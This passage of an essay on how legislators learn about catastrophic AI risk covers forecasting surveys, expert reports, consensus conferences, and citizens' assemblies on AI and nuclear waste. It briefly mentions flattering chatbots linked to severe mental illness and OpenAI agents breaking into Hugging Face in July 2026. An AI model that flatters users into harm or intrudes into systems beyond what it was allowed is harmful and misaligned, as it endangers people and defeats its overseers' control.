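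The experts' more accurate forecasts of AI progress do not show that they are right about extinction. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in other technologies, and there they were further off. For example, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple rule that nothing will change. The correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their views on long-term risk were all close to zero.

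The superforecasters' mistake about AI progress also matters for their forecasts of extinction. After the tournament, the organisers asked what the extinction risk by 2100 would be if AI that could fully replace human labour arrived by 2070. Superforecasters who answered raised their median from 0.225 to 1 percent, and experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. If the superforecasters expected powerful AI too late, their own answers imply that their original figure was too low. But the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed that such AI arrives, so the speed of progress explains only a little of the disagreement.

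The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, surveys the same people monthly for three years, which shows who changes their mind and when. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts (computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and think-tank staff), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In 2026, the panel again answered a question from its first wave about AI's effect on society by 2040, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

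Repeating a survey doesn't help if the question is confusing. The first wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. A panellist who answers 30 percent for "rapid" may think that rapid progress has a 30 percent chance, or may be sure that progress will be middling and that 30 percent of the panel will call it rapid. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* complained that it blurred this difference when reporting the answers, and the institute corrected the text.

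The panel's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophic risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. In the rapid case, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The panel thus gave legislators an estimate of how much the risk depends on the speed of AI progress, which the tournament's main questions did not provide.

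The panellists also gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not meet the forecast's terms because Anthropic had already released the models. Few legislators would see much difference between restricting a first release and suspending access afterwards, and checking the forecast only against its exact wording would miss how close it came to being fulfilled.

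### Reports that everyone signs

The *International AI Safety Report* describes disagreement among experts but does not quantify it. Its first edition, in January 2025, noted that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought the chance modest but worth attention because the harm would be so great. A legislator could not tell from this whether the sceptics make up a tenth of the field or half of it. The 2026 edition likewise says that AI progress might level off by 2030, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically, without giving odds for any of these.

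This caution has some advantages. The report's writers have the final word on its content, whereas governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line. Nominees from many countries still review the draft, so opponents can't easily dismiss it as the work of one camp. The report also has space to explain the abilities and circumstances that loss of control would require, while an expert in the Delphi study could give "AI misalignment" a number after reading a definition of a few lines. But the field was moving too fast for a yearly report, so Bengio's team published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025.

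The United Nations now has its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's first report, presented in Geneva in July at a meeting open to all 193 member states. The panel's 40 members come from all five UN regions, and Bengio chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. Like the *International AI Safety Report*, the panel warns that clear evidence may come too late to act on, and it makes no policy recommendations, which the chairs thought would politicise the evidence.

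Tanner and colleagues mostly pick out findings that people can already measure or observe. The United States and China hold about 75 and 15 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. Flattering chatbots have been linked to severe mental illness. The trend in agents' abilities is clearly relevant to loss of control, but delegates would have to judge for themselves how much it raises the chance of a disaster.

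Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion of the summits at the Forum for Cooperation on AI without naming speakers. Participants saw views on AI risk converging, partly because the two reports cover similar dangers. That similarity is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because Bengio leads both reports.

### Numbers without a track record

Anyone who compares the surveys will find figures that seem to contradict one another:

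| Survey | What AI has to cause | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, through dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | An event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median expert) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, after rapid progress | 2100 | 10% (median expert) |
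| Hadshar, 2022 forecasts | Deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 12% (median AI expert) |

Most, but not all, of the variation comes from the thresholds, since a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people and LEAP asked about an event with 50 deaths. The LEAP experts gave that event a 62 percent chance overall and thought there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 if it came at all. Together these imply a chance of roughly 16 percent by 2031. Yet the Delphi experts gave a higher chance, 21.5 percent, to something apparently much worse, within a shorter time and from only one of 24 risks. They may have been counting harms that LEAP's question left out, such as the collapse of democratic norms, or they may have been more worried than the LEAP experts.

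Critics object that such numbers give legislators a false sense of precision, and the way the numbers have been used supports this objection. Saeri and colleagues warn that their numbers summarise what experts believe, that 10 percent is only a convenient line for comparison, and that small changes in the definitions could push a risk across it. Yet MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the plain-language page about the study, states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of how much risk is worth accepting for faster growth, uses 0.38 percent, the median estimate of 88 superforecasters who had underestimated AI, for a scenario called "Nothing Ever Changes". The paper acknowledges that its inputs are rough guesses, but a figure as exact as 0.38 percent still looks like a measurement.

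The usual reply is that leaving probabilities unstated is worse because it can hide disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report* describes loss of control of AI as having an "uncertain likelihood", a phrase that someone who puts the risk at 0.38 percent and someone who puts it at 20 percent could both accept. They would not discover this until they had to vote on an expensive policy.

A legislator's vote on a safety rule implies a judgement about the probability of disaster, even if the legislator never states one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs $2 billion a year and would halve the yearly chance of a disaster costing $200 billion. The rule pays for itself if that chance is above 2 percent, because half of it multiplied by $200 billion is then more than $2 billion. A legislator who votes against the rule on grounds of cost is implicitly judging that the probability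 is lower. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly examines what probability of extinction a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth.

False precision is therefore less of a problem than it seems, because the legislator needs to know only whether the risk is above or below 2 percent. If nearly all the experts agree on that, a rough survey is enough. If they are as divided as the institute's 22 participants, an average will not help, and the legislator has to find out why the low estimates are low. The tournament's sceptics gave reasons that a committee could examine, such as the difficulty of reaching people in remote places. A biologist could tell the committee whether an engineered virus would reach them.

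## Consensus conferences

In a consensus conference, about 15 lay people write the questions, choose the experts who will answer them and then write a joint report. In surveys and expert panels, the organisers choose the questions. In principle, a lay panel could raise a danger that officials had overlooked. Researchers have evaluated several of these conferences but have not measured whether any panel did this.

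### From medical experts to lay people

According to Guston (1998), in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*, the American medical conferences that inspired the Danish format began as a way to settle a controversy over breast cancer screening. At each one, experts spent three or four days on a medical technology, such as dental implants or magnetic resonance imaging, and wrote a joint assessment of its safety and effectiveness. Wallace (2001), in *The issue of framing and consensus conferences*, counts more than 100 such conferences in Europe by 1995.

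Denmark's parliament had set up the Danish Board of Technology in the mid-1980s, amid public concern about technologies such as nuclear energy, and told it to stimulate public debate. The board kept the joint report but gave the seats on the panel to ordinary citizens and turned the experts into witnesses. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, gives two reasons for the change. Policymakers would learn more about the social side of a new technology, and the event would get the public talking about it. The first lay conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. The usual Danish procedure takes eight days, spread over about three months:

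1. The board chooses a topic. It invites suggestions every year, and sometimes a member of parliament or a committee asks for a conference.
2. An advisory committee prepares briefing material and a list of possible experts.
3. The organisers recruit 10 to 25 people. Early European organisers advertised for volunteers, while others drew names by lot and balanced the group by characteristics such as sex.
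4. The panel meets for two weekends to study the subject, write its questions and pick experts from the list.
5. The experts answer the questions in public for two days. The panel withdraws from time to time to write more.
6. The panel spends two days writing its report. In some conferences the experts may reply, and the panel may then revise its text.
7. The panel presents the report to decision-makers in front of an audience. Parliament has no duty to act on it.

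The panel is meant to reach agreement through discussion and not by majority vote, according to *The Danish Consensus Conference*.

### What the panel controls

*Scenario workshops and consensus conferences* (Andersen and Jæger, 1999) describes the citizens at a consensus conference as setting its agenda. At a legislative hearing, a witness has to wait for a member to ask the right question. In July 2023, Stuart Russell told US senators how nuclear regulators limit the probability of a core accident, and the next senator asked where AI chips come from. A consensus panel that heard the same remark could withdraw, write a question about what limit would suit AI, and put it to Russell and one of his critics the next day. Panellists also don't need to win votes or record campaign clips.

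Panellists have only partial control, because the organisers still choose the topic, the briefing material and the list of experts. Wallace, a Greenpeace scientist, objects that panellists cannot call for perspectives missing from the list and seldom hear one expert rebut another. Panellists are also unlikely to ask about a danger they have never heard of. Unless they think of it themselves, they have to learn about it from the briefing or from an expert's answer.

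Ordinary good sense may also lead lay panels to discount remote risks. "No consensus conference has ever come up with screwy proposals," the sociologist Steve Fuller told Cartlidge (1999) in *The public enters the nuclear debate*. He added that the conclusions were possibly a little conservative. This record should reassure anyone who doubts that lay people can handle technical subjects, but it is less reassuring when the danger itself sounds screwy, as the loss of control of AI did to most people until recently.

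### Denmark, the United States and France

The best evidence that conferences influence law comes from Denmark. Cartlidge reports two bans that Denmark's parliament passed after conferences held in 1989. One stopped producers from irradiating any food other than dry spices, and the other stopped employers and insurers from using genetic tests to decide whom to hire or insure. Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed members of parliament by post, interviewed some in depth and used an opinion poll to find out whether the public knew about the conferences. According to Guston, Joss asked whether the reports had led to laws or guidelines and whether they had been useful in party discussions and parliamentary debates. Joss concluded that participation should help a parliament assess technology but not replace its judgment.

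Those questions show what politicians did with a report, but not whether the panel had named a danger that the board had missed. The two bans dealt with harms that officials could easily foresee, and neither concerned a possible catastrophe. The Danish results may also be hard to repeat. Some Danish conferences had little or no direct effect on policy, and Hendriks found little evidence of substantial effects outside Denmark. The board had regular contact with parliamentarians, which most foreign organisers lacked. It lost that position in 2012, when it became an independent foundation after the government withdrew its funding.

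The first American conference on the Danish model, on "Telecommunications and the Future of Democracy", took place near Boston in April 1997. A group of universities, nonprofits and public funders ran it for about $64,000. Seven to nine months later, Guston's students interviewed 37 people by telephone, including 14 of the 15 panellists and 14 of the 16 experts. Guston looked for effects on official decisions, policymakers' thinking, the experts and organisers, and lay people's knowledge.

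Nobody could name a law, regulation or budget that the panel had changed. The organisers had not made policy change a main goal, and the panel's freedom to write its own questions had made it less likely. Staff had briefed the panellists on upcoming legislation, but the panellists chose to avoid anything already on the official agenda. They discussed internet access, lifelong education, rules on content and the governance of new technology. Respondents from government thought the resulting four-page statement was too broad and badly timed, since Congress had passed a major telecommunications act the year before.

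None of the panel's four subjects was a severe risk, and Guston did not ask whether the panel had raised any new risks. Of the 20 experts, organisers and committee members, 11 had learned something about citizen participation, but only three had learned anything about telecommunications. One said that such panels are "nice but reveal no special insight". These answers are a reason to doubt that lay panels will tell specialists about unfamiliar dangers, although a conference on internet access gave the panel little chance to do so.

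In 1998 the French government turned to a conference to get out of a political difficulty. *Between Consensus and Citizens* (Marris and Joly, 1999) describes how the previous government had allowed companies to sell a genetically modified maize but had not let farmers grow it. In November 1997 the new government authorised cultivation and, in the same press release, promised a public debate. The parliamentary office for technology assessment had six months to organise the conference, half the usual time, and held it during the football World Cup in France.

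The office kept tight control. Its committee consisted of four scientists who were already advising the member of parliament in charge, Jean-Yves Le Déaut, and three social scientists, with nobody from industry or the campaign groups. The committee sent the speakers for the preparatory weekends a list of themes to cover, "even if they seem to you unimportant or complex". Both the themes and the list of experts came from an inquiry Le Déaut was already running, so the panel was unlikely to hear of a danger that no one had mentioned to him. But the inquiry heard more than 200 people, including environmentalists and consumer groups, so the list of themes was probably long.

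The panellists interrupted their teachers and made them go back to points the panel thought important. Marris and Joly point out that panels in other countries had behaved in the same way, and that their reports usually set conditions for a technology and its oversight instead of giving a verdict for or against it. The French government never explicitly answered the panel's recommendations.

The office also refused to set up an official evaluation, so nobody systematically compared the panel's questions with the organisers' themes. A researcher could still make the comparison, because the office filmed all the sessions. They could list the dangers in the briefing and those in the panel's questions and report, then count the ones that appear only on the panel's list. It would be harder to tell whether a panellist thought of a danger unaided or heard it from a speaker.

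Ten years later, American organisers ran the first consensus conference to cover the whole United States, the National Citizens' Technology Forum of 2008. It discussed the use of new technologies to enhance human abilities. Philbrick and Barandiaran (2009), in *The National Citizens' Technology Forum*, call it a proof of concept. It showed that organisers could run one across three time zones, and that the format suited American political norms. Both findings concern whether the procedure works, not whether the participants found risks that the organisers had missed.

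### Radioactive waste in Britain, 1999

Radioactive waste resembles catastrophic AI risk more closely than telecommunications or modified maize does, because it could severely harm people who have no say in today's decisions. Lord Tombs, who had chaired the House of Lords inquiry into the subject, told the Lords that the waste has to stay isolated for hundreds of thousands of years (Hansard, 1999). In 1997 the British government refused to let Nirex, the nuclear industry's waste company, build an underground laboratory near the Sellafield nuclear site in north-west England, which left the country without a workable policy for its long-lived waste.

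In May 1999 the UK Centre for Economic and Environmental Development (UK CEED), a charity, held a consensus conference on radioactive waste in London. A government science office, a research council and Nirex itself paid for it. The remit, reproduced in the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, covered the "effective and publicly acceptable long-term management" of civil and military waste, especially the more radioactive kinds, and let the panel consider anything it thought relevant.

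A market research company recruited 15 people at random, balanced by sex, education and region. During the two preparatory weekends, the participants chose 22 experts to question. At the conference, each expert spoke for five minutes, as witnesses do in Congress, and then faced questions and debate. The audience could hand in written questions.

The panellists used their freedom to ask about the future of nuclear power, which the remit did not mention. They tried to avoid people from either side of the nuclear debate and relied on "independent" consultants. The three they heard on the future of nuclear power all turned out to favour it. Wallace, whose organisation wanted to end nuclear power, reports that this frustrated the panel, and blames the organisers for not warning them. But the panel heard opponents of nuclear power on other questions, and both sides praised its report.

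Two months earlier, Tombs's committee had published its conclusions after 16 months of work. The environment department, DEFRA, printed the panel's ten conclusions in *Managing Radioactive Waste Safely* (2001), so the two sets of advice can be compared. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the panel had shallow burial in mind.

| Question | Lords committee, March 1999 | Citizens' panel, May 1999 |
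|---|---|---|
| Where should the waste go? | In stable rock, at least 300 metres down | Underground, at shallow depth |
| Should anyone seal it in? | Yes, once monitoring and research give enough confidence | It must stay retrievable, so that later generations can deal with it |
| Who should take charge? | An independent national commission | A neutral body appointed by the government |
| Should Britain go on reprocessing spent fuel? | Yes | Honour existing international contracts but sign no new ones |
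| Should nuclear power expand? | Not examined | Not until there is an adequate way to deal with the waste |

The panel set no numerical standard for safety. Lord Oxburgh, who had helped to plan the conference, told the House of Lords that under existing rules a person's risk of dying because of releases from a repository had to be below one in a million. The panel neither endorsed nor questioned that limit in its ten conclusions, but it did declare that "Cost cannot be an issue."

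Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people live near a repository and each faces a one-in-a-million risk of being killed by it. The expected number of deaths is 0.01. Spending £1 billion to halve the risk would prevent 0.005 expected deaths, at a cost of £200 billion per death prevented. If cost cannot be an issue, the government should spend the money. The panellists may have meant only that people today should not save money at the expense of their descendants. That is a reasonable moral position, but it doesn't help a minister decide when the waste is safe enough.

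The panel responded to the long timescale by keeping options open. It was impressed by transmutation, which uses a reactor or a particle accelerator to turn long-lived radioactive material into shorter-lived or stable forms. Peter Beck of the Royal Institute of International Affairs told the panel that this could cut the time the material stays dangerous from hundreds of thousands of years to hundreds. Another witness, Kathleen Sullivan, replied that the idea "feeds the myth of 'final solutions'" and lets the industry do as it likes. The panel sided with Beck and called for intensive research.

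DEFRA was much less hopeful two years later. It called transmutation only a partial solution because it would work on only some long-lived materials. Transmutation would also require new plants and might expose workers to more radiation. If no better solution arrives, somebody will have to watch over retrievable waste for longer than any state has lasted. Tombs's committee had rejected indefinite storage at or near the surface because it thought this would rely too heavily on future generations and on "the stability of society itself". The panel did not address a breakdown of society in its ten conclusions.

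The panel also did not mention a deliberate attack on the waste. After 11 September 2001, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, called for an urgent safety review that would allow for "extreme terrorist intervention". The panel could not have foreseen those attacks, but specialists were already thinking about terrorism. Tombs told the Lords in October 1999 that plutonium was attractive to terrorists.

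The panel's ten conclusions do not appear to raise any severe risk that UK CEED had left out, though no evaluator checked this. The panel's main addition was a condition on policy, that Britain should not expand nuclear power before dealing with the waste. Greenpeace had complained beforehand that the organisers were leaving out the question of whether to produce more waste at all, and the panel took up at least part of that question. According to Wallace, one panellist held a minority view, but the ten conclusions do not mention it.

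The government responded politely but slowly. The environment minister, Michael Meacher, promised the panel that there was "no question of this report disappearing into oblivion" and agreed that the waste should be underground, monitorable and retrievable, but his department committed only to considering the panel's views. There was little public pressure to do more because media interest was minimal, as Mathieson (2000) concedes on behalf of Nirex in *Status of the UK Programme for Management of Radioactive Waste*. The government had planned to publish a consultation paper in early 2000 but did not publish it until September 2001. In it, DEFRA wrote that it had "fully taken into account" the panel's conclusions, proposed an independent advisory body and put off deciding what to do with the waste.

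In July 2002, more than three years after the conference, the government announced that body, the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM). The Open University describes it as a key recommendation of the panel, but Tombs's committee had asked for a national commission before the panel met, so the panel probably strengthened an existing proposal. CoRWM went on to consult four more citizens' panels of 12 to 16 people, according to the school science magazine Catalyst. The UK Government's *Public dialogue on geological disposal and working with communities* confirms that British policy is now geological disposal, which is closer to what the Lords committee wanted than to shallow, retrievable storage.

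### Conferences on AI

No consensus conference of note has dealt with AI. The closest recent equivalents were either broader or more limited. The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Citizen Workshop* (2025) reports on a discussion among 26 citizens about AI in public services. The board's examples were having a child, needing mental health support and finding a job, so participants had little reason to bring up engineered pandemics or loss of control. Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI during its 2024 EU presidency. The panel's members, chosen by lot, met over three weekends, according to the final report on the website of Missions Publiques, a French organisation that runs public consultations.

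Consensus conferences take six to 18 months to prepare, which is a bigger problem than their cost. The US Senate held its "Rogue AI" hearing about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but a consensus conference commissioned on the day of the break-in would not have produced its report before January 2027. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, because Hendriks estimated in 2005 that a conference cost between $70,000 and $200,000, which is small compared with the sums at stake in AI.

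Catastrophic AI risk is also too broad to suit a consensus conference well. The Danish Board of Technology found that conferences work best on topics that are current, controversial and clearly defined, and that involve expert knowledge. Catastrophic AI risk is not clearly defined, since it ranges from homemade viruses to machines that escape human control. An organiser could narrow it to a single question that fifteen people could answer in a few weekends, such as whether a company may release a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. But choosing the danger in advance would give the panel much less chance to identify one that nobody had thought of.

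## Citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies have taken up AI several times, although consensus conferences have not. Unlike a consensus conference, an assembly can settle disputes by vote, so a danger that worries only some members is more likely to reach the final text. But members of the AI assemblies so far have written a lot about deepfakes, jobs and data protection, and very little about mass deaths or loss of control.

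### French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025

The EPFL AI Center, part of the federal technology institute in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI with the University of Geneva over two weekends in November 2025. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in deliberation by people chosen by lot, designed and ran the sessions. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes most of the steps in enough detail for a reader to follow them.

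The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses from the French-speaking areas, balanced by age and sex. The organisers sent everyone a short questionnaire on AI and asked whether they would spend four days at an assembly. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were interested and free on all four days. The organisers drew 40 of them by lot, adjusting each person's chances so that the group would resemble the region in age, sex, education and political position. The 21 men and 19 women came from every French-speaking canton and ranged from the far left to the far right.

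| Day | Speakers the organisers name | What the members did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November | Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center; Isabelle Chappuis and Gerhard Andrey, members of the national parliament | Agreed on rules for discussion and began work on a preamble |
| 2 November | Salathé again; Olga Baranova of CH++, a Swiss technology policy group | Identified eight groups of issues in workshops and a preference vote |
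| 15 November | None | Cut the eight groups to five and gave each one or two objectives |
| 16 November | None | Drafted, debated and voted on proposals, correcting the wording on a large screen |

On the third day, the members had to choose the five most important groups of issues. They merged some groups into others and set one aside as a separate theme, on the understanding that parts of it could come up under other headings. The EPFL AI Center doesn't name the original eight groups or the one that the members set aside. The five that remained were:

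- **The role of the state.** The members wanted a national AI strategy, a new federal office for AI and lasting money for research.
- **Access and education.** They asked for public training in how to use AI, and for more funding for sports clubs, theatres and other places where people meet in person.
- **Work.** They proposed a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and help with retraining.
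- **Where content comes from.** They wanted a label for human-made work and stronger copyright.
- **Responsible practices.** They called for legislation, an independent audit body and a federal task force against cybercrime that AI has made worse.

The organisers count 20 proposals, but their English translation lists 19 because it gives three proposals for the last issue instead of four. The task force comes closest to addressing a catastrophic risk, since a large enough cyberattack could be catastrophic, but its purpose is to fight cybercrime in general.

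### Why no proposal dealt with uncontrollable AI

In the questionnaire before the assembly, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59 percent for job losses and 50 percent for biased decisions. This is weak evidence of their priorities, because they could worry about everything on the list. But the organisers also asked them to choose at most two aims for Swiss AI policy. According to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, 40 percent chose preventing uncontrolled AI, just behind the 41 percent who chose ethical guidelines and transparency. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3 percent of all choices, while preventing unemployment and supporting workers received 9.1 percent. Yet the assembly devoted one of its five issues to work and none to uncontrolled AI.

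The subject does appear in the preamble, which the organisers compiled from members' remarks at the end of the assembly. The members did not want AI to make decisions for them and called for limits on its ability to decide on its own. They also thought AI might be developing too fast for politics. But a legislator could not tell from this which decisions to restrict or who should enforce the limits. The members seem to have been thinking mostly about dependence and personal choice, since they also urged people to keep human friends and not to treat AI as a person.

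The choice of speakers may explain the gap. Salathé's first talk covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs and Swiss projects. The two politicians discussed digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. None of the four named speakers is known mainly for work on catastrophic risk, so a member worried about runaway AI may have had nobody to ask what a government could do about it. However, the organisers name only the main speakers, and somebody may have raised the subject in answer to a question.

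The members were also looking for things that Swiss institutions could do. A federal office can pay for retraining, but it has little power over a model that a company trains in California. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the members did ask for international rules on copyright and could have asked for them on dangerous models too.

Loss of control may have been among the eight groups of issues before the members cut them to five. It could be the theme they set aside, or they could have merged it into the role of the state without mentioning it in the wording. A written list of the eight groups would settle this.

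The assembly's members may also have been less worried than the people who answered the questionnaire. Chance alone is unlikely to account for this. If 40 people were drawn at random from a population in which 63 percent were worried, a majority would be worried in about 94 draws out of 100. The members, however, came from volunteers, who may differ from other respondents. Every member had filled in the questionnaire, so the organisers could check, but their report doesn't give the members' answers separately.

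Finally, the members may have discussed uncontrollable AI and decided that it was less urgent than they had thought. The 39 members who completed an exit questionnaire reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before, a statistically significant change. Legislators should take the members' silence on loss of control seriously if the members had heard good arguments on both sides, but it is no evidence about the danger if nobody had explained it to them. The EPFL AI Center's report does not show which of these explanations is right, and the members had agreed to keep their group discussions confidential.

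### Belgium and other AI panels

For Belgium's 2024 citizens' panel, the organisers sent 16,200 letters, received 1,170 positive replies and drew 60 members, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). Each member received 320 euros for the whole panel. The organisers wanted the members to set the direction, so they started with the members' own thoughts and feelings about AI. They showed them 15 applications but left out the technical workings because they considered the members' expertise "social and human, not technological". That is reasonable for discussing jobs or deepfakes, but it is hard to judge whether an AI system might escape control without knowing something about how developers train it.

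The members still came closer to severe risks than the Swiss did. Their introduction includes a poem by one of them that compares AI with TNT and the splitting of the atom. They asked for four things that bear on disasters:

- People must keep ultimate responsibility for what machines do in war.
- EU countries should build a joint cyber defence that protects critical infrastructure.
- Workers should keep enough basic knowledge to take over when an AI system fails, for instance in a cyberattack or power cut.
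- The EU should push for global agreements on AI, as countries have made on nuclear weapons and landmines.

The members also wanted the EU to be able to force companies to withdraw AI systems after misuse. A government could use that power against a model that helps people make biological weapons, though the members did not give this example. They listed ethics (including the use of AI in armed conflict), the climate and social justice as subjects for global agreements. When they wrote about the risk of losing control, they meant Europe's control over which AI products other countries develop.

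The Belgian members also left with a better opinion of AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatened employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, even though they had just written that it could eliminate 7 percent of jobs. The first afternoon of demonstrations may have helped reassure them. Experts who learn more about AI safety tend to be more worried about catastrophe, so what a panel learns about AI matters as well as how much it learns.

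Petit and Oleart (2026) make a harsher criticism in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, after observing the Belgian panel and an earlier EU panel on virtual worlds, both run by the consultancy Missions Publiques with partner organisations. They argue that the organisers framed the subject so that the members' recommendations would fit existing EU policy, which technology companies had influenced. Their term "citizenwashing" means using a panel to make a policy look as though the public had chosen it. They accept that a panel can agree with a government without being manipulated.

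The Belgian recommendations support part of this argument. Like EU leaders, the members wanted more investment in European AI and worried about falling behind. But they also called monopolies unsustainable, suggested taxing profits from AI, and objected that the EU's AI Act treats deepfakes as low risk. These positions would be unlikely in a text written to please technology companies. The members had little chance of changing the act, however, because EU governments gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, four days before the panel presented its results.

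In November 2023 the UK government hosted its first AI Safety Summit, which was about the dangers of the most advanced models. That week Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data and AI, brought 11 people from across England to London, where they questioned experts, went to public events and followed the summit. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports that their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI. Such a body could deal with engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI, which no country can contain alone, but it could equally deal with copyright, and the recommendation sets no priority among these issues.

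In May 2026 California opened an online consultation, Engaged California, to all its residents, whereas a citizens' assembly selects its members by lot. The three themes with the most support, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), were making AI companies answer for harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's use of resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. California had already legislated on loss of control and biological weapons in SB 53, its law on catastrophic AI risk, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed eight months before the state asked residents generally what worried them about AI.

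The EU's latest panel, in autumn 2026, was about democracy. About 150 people from all 27 member states met three times and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) lists AI among their subjects, along with social media, inequality and preparing for crises. The Commission had not asked about catastrophic AI risk, though it could have come up under several of these subjects.

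| Panel | Who took part | Closest the panel came to a catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 people drawn by lot | A task force on cybercrime; limits on autonomous decisions, in the preamble |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 people drawn by lot | Human responsibility in war, joint cyber defence, global agreements |
| People's Panel on AI, UK, 2023 | 11 people from across England | A global governing body |
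| Engaged California, 2026 | Any resident | Rules for safe use |
| European panel on democracy, 2026 | About 150 people drawn by lot | Discussion of crisis preparedness |

No entry in the right-hand column includes a death toll or a probability. Members seem to have treated severe AI risks as reasons for better institutions, without judging how likely those risks were.

### Nuclear waste in South Australia, 2016

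The best example of an assembly deciding about a remote and severe danger concerns nuclear waste. In May 2016 a royal commission in South Australia recommended that the state store and dispose of other countries' spent nuclear fuel. It expected this to bring in A$257 billion over 120 years and to cost A$145 billion. Jay Weatherill, the state's premier, put the idea to two citizens' juries, which are smaller or shorter versions of an assembly.

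The first jury, of about 50 people, picked out the parts of the commission's report that the public most needed to discuss. The second was unusually large, with more than 300 residents who met for six days in October and November. They were asked under what circumstances, if any, the state could take in foreign waste. The words "if any" allowed them to reject the whole plan instead of only attaching conditions to it.

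About two-thirds of the jurors rejected the project under any circumstances. The remaining third would have gone ahead if the state met certain conditions, and the jury reported both positions. The majority objected that Aboriginal communities had not consented and that the commission's financial forecasts rested on untested assumptions. Many jurors also did not trust the government to carry out the project, and some doubted that the waste would be safe.

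Only the last of these reasons required a judgment about the chance of a leak. The objection about consent holds whatever that chance is, and the financial objection is about a different risk, that the state would spend billions on a site and attract too few customers. Distrust of the government is also a judgment about safety, so it is relevant even to someone who compares dangers by expected loss. The engineers' estimates assume that somebody competent will run the site for a century and watch over it afterwards. The jurors thought that assumption was weak, and if it fails, a low calculated probability of a leak offers little reassurance.

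The jury had more effect than any of the AI panels. The opposition leader, Steven Marshall, withdrew his party's support for the plan within days. Weatherill suggested a referendum, but by June 2017 he had declared the plan dead. A state law from 2000 already banned facilities for imported nuclear waste, so the government could follow the jury's verdict without passing new legislation.

A citizens' assembly on AI that rejected a dangerous technology would be in the opposite position, because companies can develop more powerful models unless a law stops them. Even if a jury of 300 people voted two to one against superintelligence, development would continue until a legislature passed a law to stop it.

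### Proposals for an assembly on the pace of AI

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, now want an assembly to consider the much larger question of how fast companies should develop the most powerful models. They have argued for governing AI with randomly chosen citizens since *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023).

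Landemore and Tang (2026) open *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* with an agreement between rivals. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower progress and promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours. Landemore and Tang think this changes little by itself, because each company fears the others will speed ahead, and the American and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other.

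They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game theory model based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can leave at any time to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. Everyone prefers the stag, and a hunter goes after the hare only when he doubts that the others will stay. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the temporary lead that one company or country gains by racing.

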